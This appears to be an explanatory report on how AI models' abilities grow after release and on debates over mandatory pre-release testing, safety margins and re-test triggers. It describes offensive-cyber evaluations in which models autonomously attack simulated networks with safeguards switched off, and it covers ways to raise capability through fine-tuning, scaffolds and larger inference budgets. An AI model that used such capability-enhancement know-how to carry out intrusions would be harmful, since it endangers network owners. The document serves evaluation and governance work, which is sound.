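# Capability gains after release and the case for mandatory pre-release testing of AI models

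## What is tested before release and what can change afterwards

A pre-release test of an artificial intelligence (AI) model evaluates what the model can do, or how well its safeguards hold, before the developer offers the model to users. The tests that matter most for public policy check for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Developers run such tests themselves, and some also give early access to outside testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023. Much of this testing is voluntary, and proposals for a testing mandate would make it a legal duty.

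A model's abilities can improve after the tests those proposals would require. Its developer, its customers and sometimes people with no connection to either can get more out of it, often at low cost, without building a new model. Disagreement over mandatory testing is largely about how to respond to these later gains.

### From training to release

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. The model's weights are the numbers that record those strengths, and anyone who has a copy of them has a copy of the model.

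The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages, two of which set the weights. In pre-training, the main training run, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later run that adjusts the weights for a particular task or style. A developer might train on worked examples from one field, or reward answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as code that runs correctly.

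Users rarely use a model on its own. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. Many systems also include a scaffold (some writers say "harness"), which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop for working in steps. People usually use "AI agent" to mean a model with a scaffold.

Inference means running a finished model, and inference compute is the computing power this takes. Testers commonly measure it in tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes, so a token budget caps how much work a model can put into a task. Newer "reasoning" models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which makes them better at hard problems and more expensive to run.

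AI models are released in two main ways. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users reach the model through an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall them. Developers also keep updating their products after release, often by continual fine-tuning, because this avoids repeating the main training run.

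### A cyber test, step by step

In April 2026 AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a report on its pre-release tests of a model from the American company Anthropic. The evaluation is a good example because nearly all of it is public.

Some of the testers' first tasks for the model were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which it must find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. These test one skill at a time. A real intrusion combines dozens of steps, so AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it.

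A language model only produces text, so the testers also need a scaffold, which turns the text into commands, runs them and feeds back the results. AISI's scaffold is deliberately simple. A long attack generates more text than a model can read at once, so the scaffold periodically replaces the older part of the record with a summary. This is called compaction. AISI let each attempt on the range use up to 100 million tokens.

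Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access to them. It did not make a stronger claim because the range had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

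To turn test results into a decision, someone has to set a danger threshold, the level of a hazardous ability at which a developer or regulator requires protective measures. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, a 2023 rule of Anthropic's. A model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and it reached the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. A model that failed nine times out of ten on every task would therefore still have triggered the measures. Anthropic deliberately set these numbers low to leave room for error. Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer might hold it back, strengthen its safeguards, or offer it only through an interface without releasing the weights.

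A model's ability and its safeguards are separate things to measure, and testers of ability often switch the safeguards off. AISI did this for its newest and hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, a better-protected network with no deliberately planted way in. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The test measured what the models can do without safeguards, and a member of the public who typed the same request into a safeguarded product might be refused.

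### Three ways to get more from the same model

Davidson and colleagues use the term post-training enhancement for any technique that improves a model's performance after the main training run, without repeating that run. They express these gains as the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Most of the enhancements that matter for testing involve fine-tuning, better scaffolds or more inference compute.

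**Fine-tuning** changes the weights, so strictly speaking it produces a different model from the one the testers saw, even if the name stays the same. The developer can do it, as can any customer who buys fine-tuning as a service from the developer and, for an open-weight model, anyone with some chips and data. The model can also generate the training data itself. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) had an open-weight model attempt a set of practice hacking challenges, then fine-tuned it on the few dozen attempts that worked. It then did better on challenges it had not trained on. Hacking suits this method because success is easy to verify by checking whether the model found the flag, a string hidden in each challenge.

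Developers also change the weights of models that outsiders have already tested. After its April report, AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a later saved version of the model's weights. AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for its predecessor. With so few attempts, chance could account for much of that difference. Chance is a less likely explanation for the newer checkpoint's success in 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems that no model had solved before.

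**A better scaffold** changes the software around the model, such as the tools it can use and how it plans, keeps notes and checks its work, but leaves the weights as they were. Anyone who can send requests to the model can build one, including ordinary customers of a closed-weight model as well as people who download an open one. Some scaffolds let a model act in new fields. Davidson and colleagues mention a system that connected a language model to robotic equipment for synthesising chemicals. The builder does not always need much skill, since Wei and colleagues had the model under study propose improvements to its own scaffold, and over repeated rounds it found better scaffolds than the original.

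Scaffolding and fine-tuning can overlap, since a developer may fine-tune a model to use a tool well. The difference still matters to a regulator, because a rule requiring developers to report changes to a model's weights would cover their own fine-tuning but not a new scaffold built by someone else.

**More inference compute** can improve results without changing the model's weights or software. The user pays for a longer attempt or for more attempts. A longer attempt gives an agent time to explore, fail and repair its mistakes, while many attempts raise the chance that one of them works. Wei and colleagues point out that repeated attempts are not always possible. An attacker can try a thousand times to crack a file on their own machine, but not to get past a login page that locks the account after a few wrong guesses.

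How much difference does the budget make? In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. If *S* is the success rate and *B* the budget, then

*S* ≈ *a* + *b* · log₂ *B*,

where *b* is the gain from each doubling. AISI gives the illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase, or about 4.6 doublings, so *b* is a little over 5 percentage points. Now suppose a regulator had put the danger threshold at 20%. A tester who stopped at 2 million tokens would place the model far below it. The same model would cross the line at about 14 million tokens, with nobody having modified anything. These are not exotic sums, either: at AISI's 50-million-token limit the average run cost around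 $10.

The actual results look much like the illustration. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones on less than 30 million. It also estimates the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, this rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours when the budget went from 2.5 to 50 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its first two ranges, covered seven models and found no budget at which the gains stopped.

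Extra compute seems to help most where an agent can check its own work, as in code, mathematics and hacking, and hacking is one of the abilities that regulators worry about. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model levelled off within the usual budget. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that laws that use the amount of training compute to select models for scrutiny may lose some of their force as developers put more compute into running models.

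### Missed capability and later gain

A model can turn out to be more capable than its test result suggested for two different reasons, which people often conflate when they argue about testing.

A model may seem to gain an ability after release because testers failed to draw out one it already had. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and it includes the choice of scaffold, prompts, budget and number of attempts. Missed capability is ability that known techniques could have shown at the time of the test. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a claim about a model that leaves out how the testers elicited the result is really a claim about a testing configuration.

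Testers sometimes knowingly measure less than a model can do. AISI caps each task at 2.5 million tokens when calculating its long-run trend, partly because models now do so well without the cap that the trend can't be calculated. Under the cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the cap, and with no improvement to the model, it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

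The other explanation is later gain, meaning ability that comes from techniques, tools or budgets that did not exist or were not in use when the test took place. For example, a developer can fine-tune a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Even a conscientious tester in March cannot fine-tune on the outputs of a model that appears in September.

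In April, Mythos Preview's score on The Last Ones was still rising when the model reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, so AISI probably did not see all of its ability at that date. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower is better read as a later gain than as ability missed in April, because that checkpoint had new weights.

Better testing before release can reduce the capability that testers miss. They can raise the compute budget until performance stops improving, try stronger scaffolds, and fine-tune the model before scoring it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting performance across a range of budgets instead of at a single one. It also finds that newer models make better use of large budgets, so a fixed small budget understates each generation by more than the last. These methods don't address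 capability gained after release, for which a regulator can only set safety margins, repeat the tests, or use controls other than testing.

In practice, deciding whether testers missed a capability or the model gained it after release is a matter of judgement, usually because of cost. If an attempt with a billion tokens is possible today but nobody would pay for it, it seems more sensible to count the result as a later gain, when the price falls and people begin to use such budgets. The testers' duty then depends on what attackers can afford and find. One developer's safety framework takes this approach, promising tests with "the tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem" that an attacker might use, which leaves out tools developed later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes this passage, praises the framework for considering that automated AI research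 might bring unforeseen enhancements, and asks for more detail on how it allows for them.

### The lower bound and what people conclude from it

Nearly all sides agree that a test score is a lower bound on what the model may do later. Davidson and colleagues stated this in 2023, and AISI said much the same of its Zero Energy results, which it wants people to read as "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

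The premise is about a model's ability at the kind of task being tested, so it doesn't directly show how much harm the model could do in the world. A score can understate that ability and still overstate the danger. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that pre-release results often overstate how useful a system is in practice, and developers have sometimes trained a model on the test questions. Zero Energy had no human defenders, one standard Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

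People who accept the premise respond to it in three ways. Some would test with a margin, setting the score that triggers protective measures some distance below the danger threshold so that a model that improves after release still stays under it. Davidson and colleagues suggest this, but add that developers who monitor how customers use a model, and step in when needed, might need a smaller margin.

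Others would put more weight on tools other than the pre-release test. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, called for earlier testing, monitoring of models inside the company, better protection of the weights against theft, and more openness. Its main reason was the harm a model can do before release, through theft or use inside the company, rather than the lower bound. METR still thought pre-release testing was probably necessary.

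The remaining option is to test again under a re-test trigger, a rule that requires a new test after a set time, a set amount of extra compute, or a defined change to the model. Laws now in force include parts of this idea. AISI's second evaluation of Mythos Preview was in effect a re-test, and the model solved a range that it had not solved in the first. But a trigger works only if somebody notices the change that should set it off, and an outsider who builds a new scaffold has no obvious reason to report it.

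## The case for testing with a safety margin

Supporters of a testing mandate argue that testing a model before release is more important if the model can improve afterward. They point out that other people will go on improving the model and that nobody may be able to undo its release, so a regulator badly needs to know beforehand how close the model already is to a dangerous ability. The regulator can then insist on a safety margin.

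### The 2023 argument for mandatory testing

The white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out the reasoning. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and did not necessarily all endorse every claim. It defines "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The word "could" is deliberate, because much of what the paper proposes has to happen before anyone knows whether a particular model is dangerous.

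A developer may not know everything its model can do, partly because particular skills can arrive abruptly as it adds compute and data, even though the model's overall error tends to fall smoothly. The paper's examples are modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. There are also far too many possible tasks for anyone to test them all.

The other reason is that customers make a model more capable after release by fine-tuning it, finding better prompts and connecting it to tools. Anderljung and colleagues call this post-deployment enhancement. In 2023 most of those tools were made for people, and the paper suggests that companies may start building tools for models, which would speed up enhancement.

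The case for testing doesn't depend on the claim that skills appear abruptly, which the paper acknowledges is disputed among researchers. Even if every skill grew smoothly during training, a customer with a new tool could still get more out of the finished model than its developer had measured. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a short statement from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that without a requirement to test intensively before and after release, dangerous abilities could go unnoticed "until it is too late to avoid severe harm".

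There is an awkward step here. If abilities can appear after release in ways that nobody foresaw, it isn't obvious how a test before release would help. The answer is in how Anderljung and colleagues would use the result. They sort models into four bands by assessed risk:

- A developer may release a model without special restrictions only if severe harm is extremely unlikely "even assuming substantial post-deployment enhancements". Their example is a chatbot that can answer elementary-school questions about biology and some high-school ones.
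- If testers find no severe risk but remain unsure what enhancements might do, the developer restricts who can obtain the weights and watches for new techniques, perhaps for 12 months. The example is an assistant that reads the biological literature as well as a person does but has no new ideas of its own.
- If some uses are dangerous and others are safe, the developer adds strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers and limits on fine-tuning.
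- If the developer cannot reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it should not release the model, and should consider deleting it.

Under these rules, a tester has to judge what the model could do after other people have worked on it, so a clean score today is not enough for an unrestricted release. The school-level chatbot passes because it is so far from helping anyone make a weapon that no plausible scaffold would close the gap. That distance is in effect a safety margin.

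The 12-month monitoring period is the weakest part of the scheme. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a model could move into the lowest band if no clear evidence of severe risk turned up in that time. But new techniques keep arriving after a year, and a developer that had then published the weights could no longer withdraw the model if it learned of a new risk. To address this, the paper proposes that developers repeat a lighter version of the risk assessment regularly, for example every three months, and before any large update. They would also keep the legal and technical ability to withdraw a model at short notice, which means not publishing the weights until doing so appears safe enough.

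To give such standards force, Anderljung and colleagues consider licensing. A developer would have to show that it met the standards to get and keep a licence to offer a new frontier model widely, much as a drug company may sell a medicine only after proper testing. They also consider a second licence for development, because thieves can steal weights before release and companies use models internally. They would reserve licensing for the highest-risk models, and thought in 2023 that it could burden the developers of existing systems out of proportion to the danger. Among other things, they worry that companies might move to countries with looser rules, that licences might entrench whoever already holds them, and that governments might fix requirements in law too early, while evaluation methods are still immature.

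The paper also cites a survey in which 98% of 51 experts agreed that leading AI labs should assess risks before deployment, and 97% that labs should keep testing for dangerous abilities afterwards. The sample was small. The questions were about what labs should do, so we can't tell from the answers how many of the experts wanted a law.

### From a test score to a margin

Anderljung and colleagues leave the size of the safety margin to judgement. Later the same year, Davidson and colleagues described how testers might build the margin into the scoring.

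Testers would start by giving the model the best enhancements available at the time. Some enhancements make a model better at almost everything, including harmful tasks. Davidson and colleagues mention a general-purpose agent that researched a person on the internet and then drafted a personalised phishing email, though with several critical mistakes. Other enhancements are narrow, like the connection to laboratory robots for synthesising chemicals. Testers who used only general-purpose tools could easily overlook the narrow ones, so they have to choose enhancements that suit the hazard they are testing for.

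Davidson and colleagues would treat even this score as a lower bound and start protective measures before a model reaches the level of ability that would cause concern. They suggest doing this by lowering either the success rate at which a task counts as passed or the number of tasks a model must pass to count as having the ability. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 rule, which set the threshold at only 10% success on half the tasks. On a 20-task test, a model that succeeded 10% of the time on ten tasks and never on the other ten would have reached the threshold with an average success rate of 5%.

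Protection does not require a ban, because a developer can keep the weights private and offer the model through an interface that it can switch off. This strengthens the argument considerably, because it makes a false alarm less harmful. If the margin is too wide, the public still gets a fairly harmless model with more safeguards than it needed, whereas a margin that is too narrow may be impossible to correct once the weights are public. The trade-off looks worse for developers and researchers who depend on open weights, because having access only through an interface is a real loss for them.

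Davidson and colleagues would allow a smaller margin for a developer who monitors customers. This depends on the developer being able to step in, for instance by blocking a risky feature or limiting how often someone may use the model. Neither control works on a copy of the model that somebody runs on their own machines. The same test score should therefore give less assurance of safety when the developer plans to publish the weights. A mandate with a single margin for every kind of release would be either too strict for models behind an interface or too lax for open ones.

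### How long a margin has to last

A safety margin only has to last until the next test, as long as the developer can still act on the result. Companies can use this to decide how large the margin should be. They usually measure progress in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a developer that uses three times as much compute and makes training three times as efficient has increased its effective compute ninefold.

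Say that effective compute grows by a factor *g* each month and that the next test is *T* months away. The margin *M*, also expressed as a multiple of effective compute, has to satisfy

*M* ≥ *g*<sup>*T*</sup>.

If effective compute doubles every three months, a twofold margin lasts three months. A company that tests every six months needs a fourfold margin, because doubling the interval between tests squares the margin required.

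A company can also schedule tests by compute, running a new one whenever effective compute has grown by a set multiple. The margin then has to be larger than that multiple. With a test at every fourfold increase and a sixfold margin, a model that had grown by almost four times since its last test would still be within the margin by a factor of about 1.5. A calendar rule is useful alongside this, because some improvements add little or nothing to training compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training run, and a new scaffold uses no training compute.

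Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set a three-month interval between evaluations and a sixfold "scaling buffer". The company's experience with them is the best public evidence of how margins work in practice. The October 2024 entry in the company's online history of the policy reviews the first year fairly candidly (Anthropic 2026).

The most recent tests had finished three days late. Staff had used the extra time to improve their elicitation, and the company concluded that the three-month deadline risked rushed, lower-quality testing, so it extended the interval to six months. Any law that requires re-testing would face the same trade-off. Frequent tests leave less time for later gains to build up, but they also leave testers less time to draw out what the model can already do. The safety margin has to cover the resulting error under either schedule.

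Some of the tests had also left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic believed that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. When *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questioned this, an Anthropic employee who had worked on the revision acknowledged significant under-elicitation, but said the model was so far below the thresholds that better testing was unlikely to have shown it crossing them. If that is right, the distance to the threshold made up for the testers' mistakes. This is one employee's account, though, and the capability report that disclosed the gaps was internal.

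The review's most important admission for policy is its last, that in one domain Anthropic had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic said that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions", and that it had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions. It thought this posed little risk while abilities grew fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

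Opponents of margins can fairly argue that a sixfold buffer looks arbitrary if the company that chose it could not confidently show that its model had one, and that writing such a figure into law would not make it less arbitrary.

The usual reply is that safety engineers routinely use margins whose exact size is debatable. Bridge designers, for example, design a bridge to carry more than the heaviest traffic they expect, because they are unsure about both the traffic and the steel. Leaving out the margin means setting it at zero, the only value that must be wrong if models improve after testing.

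The reply is a good answer to the claim that a regulator should have no margin, but a much weaker defence of any particular figure. Bridge engineers can load a beam until it breaks and learn from a long record of collapses, but regulators have no comparable record of released models that went on to acquire a dangerous ability. On the available evidence, a sixfold margin does not look generous. Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the enhancements they surveyed were each worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, at least on the tasks they helped with, so one good enhancement could use up nearly the whole margin. To help people design margins, they ask for research on how fast enhancements improve over time and whether the combined effect of several enhancements has a ceiling.

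A more precise complaint is that Anthropic's pass rule expressed the margin in success rates, while the scaling buffer expressed it as a multiple of scale. Converting between the two requires knowing how fast success on the dangerous tasks will rise as models grow, which is close to what Anthropic said it couldn't predict with confidence. A regulator could avoid the conversion by using only one unit. For example, it might require protection once a model occasionally passes a few hard tasks, without claiming to know how many months of progress that margin covers.

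Later versions of the policy rely less on numbers. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the October 2024 version had the company "routinely" check whether six months had passed, or effective compute had grown more than fourfold, since the last full assessment, and run a new one if so. The post criticized "routinely" as too loose and called for a plain commitment to a full assessment at least every six months. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic committed to assessing whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". A margin defined this way covers ordinary progress, but not surprising advances or techniques that only a few skilled attackers possess.

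In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy entirely. The version in force from July commits it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model it has publicly released. Re-examining released models on a schedule helps address later improvements, but the timing rules no longer include a multiple of compute. Anthropic will also publish an analysis between reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Both conditions concern newly deployed models, so if an outsider's scaffold made an old model much more capable, the policy would not require a new analysis until the next regular report, which could be six months away.

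The thresholds have also changed in kind. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed one. It now recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, without specifying how. A safety margin can still be part of that argument, but outsiders have no fixed number to check it against.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives the change a mixed review. GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It values the new reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself. It also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

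### From company promises to a legal duty

All of these margins were voluntary, and anyone arguing for a mandate has to explain why that isn't enough. Part of the explanation comes from Anthropic, whose old policy promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Its new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops to add protections while others go ahead, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

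This is nearly an argument for regulation, and Anthropic more or less says so. It thinks the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers, deciding who must present a safety analysis and whether it is adequate. It adds that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so it isn't asking for a fresh test before every release. A wide margin puts the developer that keeps it at a disadvantage while protecting everyone else, so companies under competitive pressure tend to provide too little of this protection. A company has an interest in explaining its weaker promises by pointing to its rivals, but this argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives.

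Other companies' promises are weaker still. For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, staff at the AI risk management organisation SaferAI scored the published safety frameworks of 12 developers in December 2025, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

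SaferAI's standard asks developers to set thresholds in pairs, so that once a model reaches a given level of risk, the developer's protections must reach a matching level. The thresholds should include a safety margin because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. Developers should also keep checking that their protections work, since an attacker with a better scaffold may defeat protections that were adequate before, even if the model has not changed.

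The frameworks did badly by this measure. The median score was 17% on risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how much risk a company accepts and how it turns that into thresholds. A framework combining the best practice on every criterion in this area would have scored only 39%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. The median was 21% on risk treatment, which includes monitoring models and comparing the results with the thresholds.

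A safety margin has to be measured from a defined threshold, so these scores are a reason to doubt that companies will keep one voluntarily. SaferAI also found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification, and that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" were frequent. It found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, which would let standards fall across the whole industry.

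The scores warrant some caution. SaferAI graded written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The scoring also involved judgement, and the benchmark came from an earlier framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, was one of the assessors. Someone who thought aviation was a poor model for AI would have chosen different criteria.

According to SaferAI, California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework. This gives these developers some reason to promise little and to be vague. If lawmakers want a safety margin, they will probably have to require one, or at least require each developer to state its margin and defend it to a reviewer who can reject it.

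### Testing at the largest budget on offer

The computing power customers can spend on each request is easier to predict than other sources of later capability gains, because the developer sets the limit and can tell testers what it will be. Caparelli Piochi, a researcher at the Université de Lorraine and the French institute Inria, bases two proposals on this in *The Inference Gap*. He presented them at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

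The case for a safety margin draws on a criticism of rules that focus on training. The EU's AI Act classifies models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations as posing systemic risk. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, roughly a third of that, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 by reasoning at length when it runs. Piochi adds that smaller models with extended reasoning can outperform models 14 times their size at standard settings. A test at a fixed, modest computing budget may therefore not measure the model as the developer will sell it.

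He would first have developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set per call. A regulator could check the declaration using signed interface specifications and auditable logs. Testers would then run the dangerous-capability evaluations at that maximum. He imagines a hacking agent built on a model too small for the strictest rules. At the standard budget, the model scores below the danger threshold. With a long reasoning budget, a place to run code and access to the latest published vulnerabilities, the same model probes a target repeatedly and tries one attack after another.

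The two proposals would make a safety margin easier to set. Under a declared ceiling, testers measure the effect of the budget directly, so the margin has to cover only the techniques and tools that arrive later. A developer would have to declare any increase in the ceiling, and a regulator could treat that as a reason to test again. Neither proposal requires a scientific breakthrough. Piochi suggests writing them into technical annexes to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and says government AI safety institutes could adopt them by updating their protocols. Cost should not be an obstacle either, since AISI's long runs were cheap.

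A per-call limit is weak because an agent may call a model hundreds of times during one task, as Piochi himself stresses, so the limit does little to restrict the total. A regulator would like to know the budget for a whole task, but customers decide that when they choose a scaffold and how long to let it run. The developer could cap each customer's total use, although an attacker with several accounts might get around the cap. Testers can do better by choosing a generous total themselves, on the assumption that an attacker would do the same.

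Piochi's third proposal would have developers log a model's full reasoning in high-risk applications and show it to auditors on request. The logs could help a regulator notice when a released model starts doing something new. He concedes that this works only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, which researchers cannot yet guarantee. He also leaves out distilled models, since they can inherit a stronger model's abilities without using more compute at run time.

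An open-weight model has no maximum inference budget for its developer to declare, because the people who download the weights choose their own budgets. Piochi would have the developer disclose inference budgets in the model's documentation, but disclosure doesn't limit the budgets people choose. A safety margin for an open model therefore has to cover every budget an attacker could afford and every technique invented after release.

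## The case for relying less on one-time tests

Critics of model-level mandates accept that a model can do more after release than it did in the test, and conclude that the test is a poor basis for a law. If ability depends on the scaffold, the token budget and whatever an attacker connects to the model, a test result describes only one of many configurations. A safety margin doesn't solve this problem, because someone still has to guess how much more the model can do in the others.

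No single author makes this whole argument. It draws on writers who were mostly addressing other questions, such as how to prevent misuse or how to determine whom a statute should cover. None of them proposes to stop testing models, and some want more testing of a different kind.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most questions about AI safety cannot be answered without specifying where and how people will use the model.

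Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email, perhaps one that mentions a deadline and asks the reader to click a link. The harm is in the page behind the link, which the model never sees. To make a model refuse every phishing request, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails. Someone planning a biological attack would mostly ask general questions about synthetic biology. Even a model that never wrote a false sentence would be useful to a propagandist. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones.

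The claim is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents or bias. Sexual images of children are an exception, because they are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

Their essay does not discuss gains after release, so applying its argument to them requires a small inference. If a model's danger depends on its surroundings, people can change those surroundings after the test without changing the model, for example by adding a new scaffold.

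Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety is not a property of the model gives less reason to doubt one-time tests than it seems to. Their examples are about whether a model can recognise and refuse a harmful request, which is a question about safeguards. Testers of ability often switch the safeguards off, so their results don't depend on whether the model has information about who is asking or why. The results do depend on the scaffold and the budget, but testers can vary both. Even if safety is not a property of the model, it can still be very useful to know that a given model, with a given scaffold, can take over a small company's network.

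Narayanan and Kapoor would keep tests for roughly this purpose. They think any model can be misused, so red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, should give early warning of new things attackers can do rather than test whether misuse is possible. They imagine a system that automates a whole attack, from gathering information on social media to hiding the traces afterwards. The Last Ones, which Mythos Preview completed in a pre-release test, is close to that.

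Some of the essay's evidence is dated for the same reason. Narayanan and Kapoor want assessments of marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other technology already make possible. They reported that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection, but they were judging the models of early 2024. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025.

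Their point about incentives has held up better. A developer that finds its model giving dangerous answers can train the answers away and avoid bad press. But a developer that builds the best possible hacking system around its own model may learn something it cannot fix, and would then have to admit to knowingly releasing a tool for attackers, so it has an incentive not to find out. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want third parties to lead this work, though they warn that a few funders had paid for much of the early outside evidence on biological risk. Their reasoning also suggests that a mandate that leaves elicitation to the developer rewards it for eliciting badly. This is a serious objection to that kind of mandate, but it can be addressed by having someone else do the testing.

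The most direct reply to the slogan is Cullen's (2024) *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, which makes the modest claim that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting. The paper calls blanket statements ruling out either kind unhelpful.

### Rules that count training compute

Lawmakers usually decide which models a testing mandate covers by training compute. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations and California's SB 53 at 10<sup>26</sup>. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, argues that inference compute weakens the link between training compute and what a model can do.

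He published the argument twice. The February version, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), includes a rule of thumb for converting one kind of compute into the other. If *P* is the compute used in pre-training and *I* is the factor by which a user scales up inference, the model performs about as well as one with effective pre-training compute *E*, where

log₁₀ *E* = log₁₀ *P* + 0.7 · log₁₀ *I*.

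Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations and run with 10,000 times as much inference compute as usual. The formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, which he rounds to 10<sup>27</sup>. The model would perform like one trained above both legal thresholds, even though its training compute is below them. It would match a model at the EU's threshold with only about 27 times the usual inference compute.

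The exponent is uncertain. Ord takes it from research suggesting that ten times more inference is worth between three and ten times more pre-training. At the bottom of that range, the model in his example would reach only 10<sup>26</sup>, and it would need a hundredfold increase in inference to reach the EU's threshold. He also warns that the benefit varies by task in ways a single formula doesn't capture. An attacker can exploit this by spending 100,000 times the usual compute on the few tasks that matter and the normal amount on everything else.

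Many ways of using extra inference stop helping after a few orders of magnitude, and getting past that plateau takes research. Ord thinks developers are doing that research quickly. OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. AISI found no plateau at any budget it tried in its cyber tests, which also suggests that a regulator shouldn't count on one in that field.

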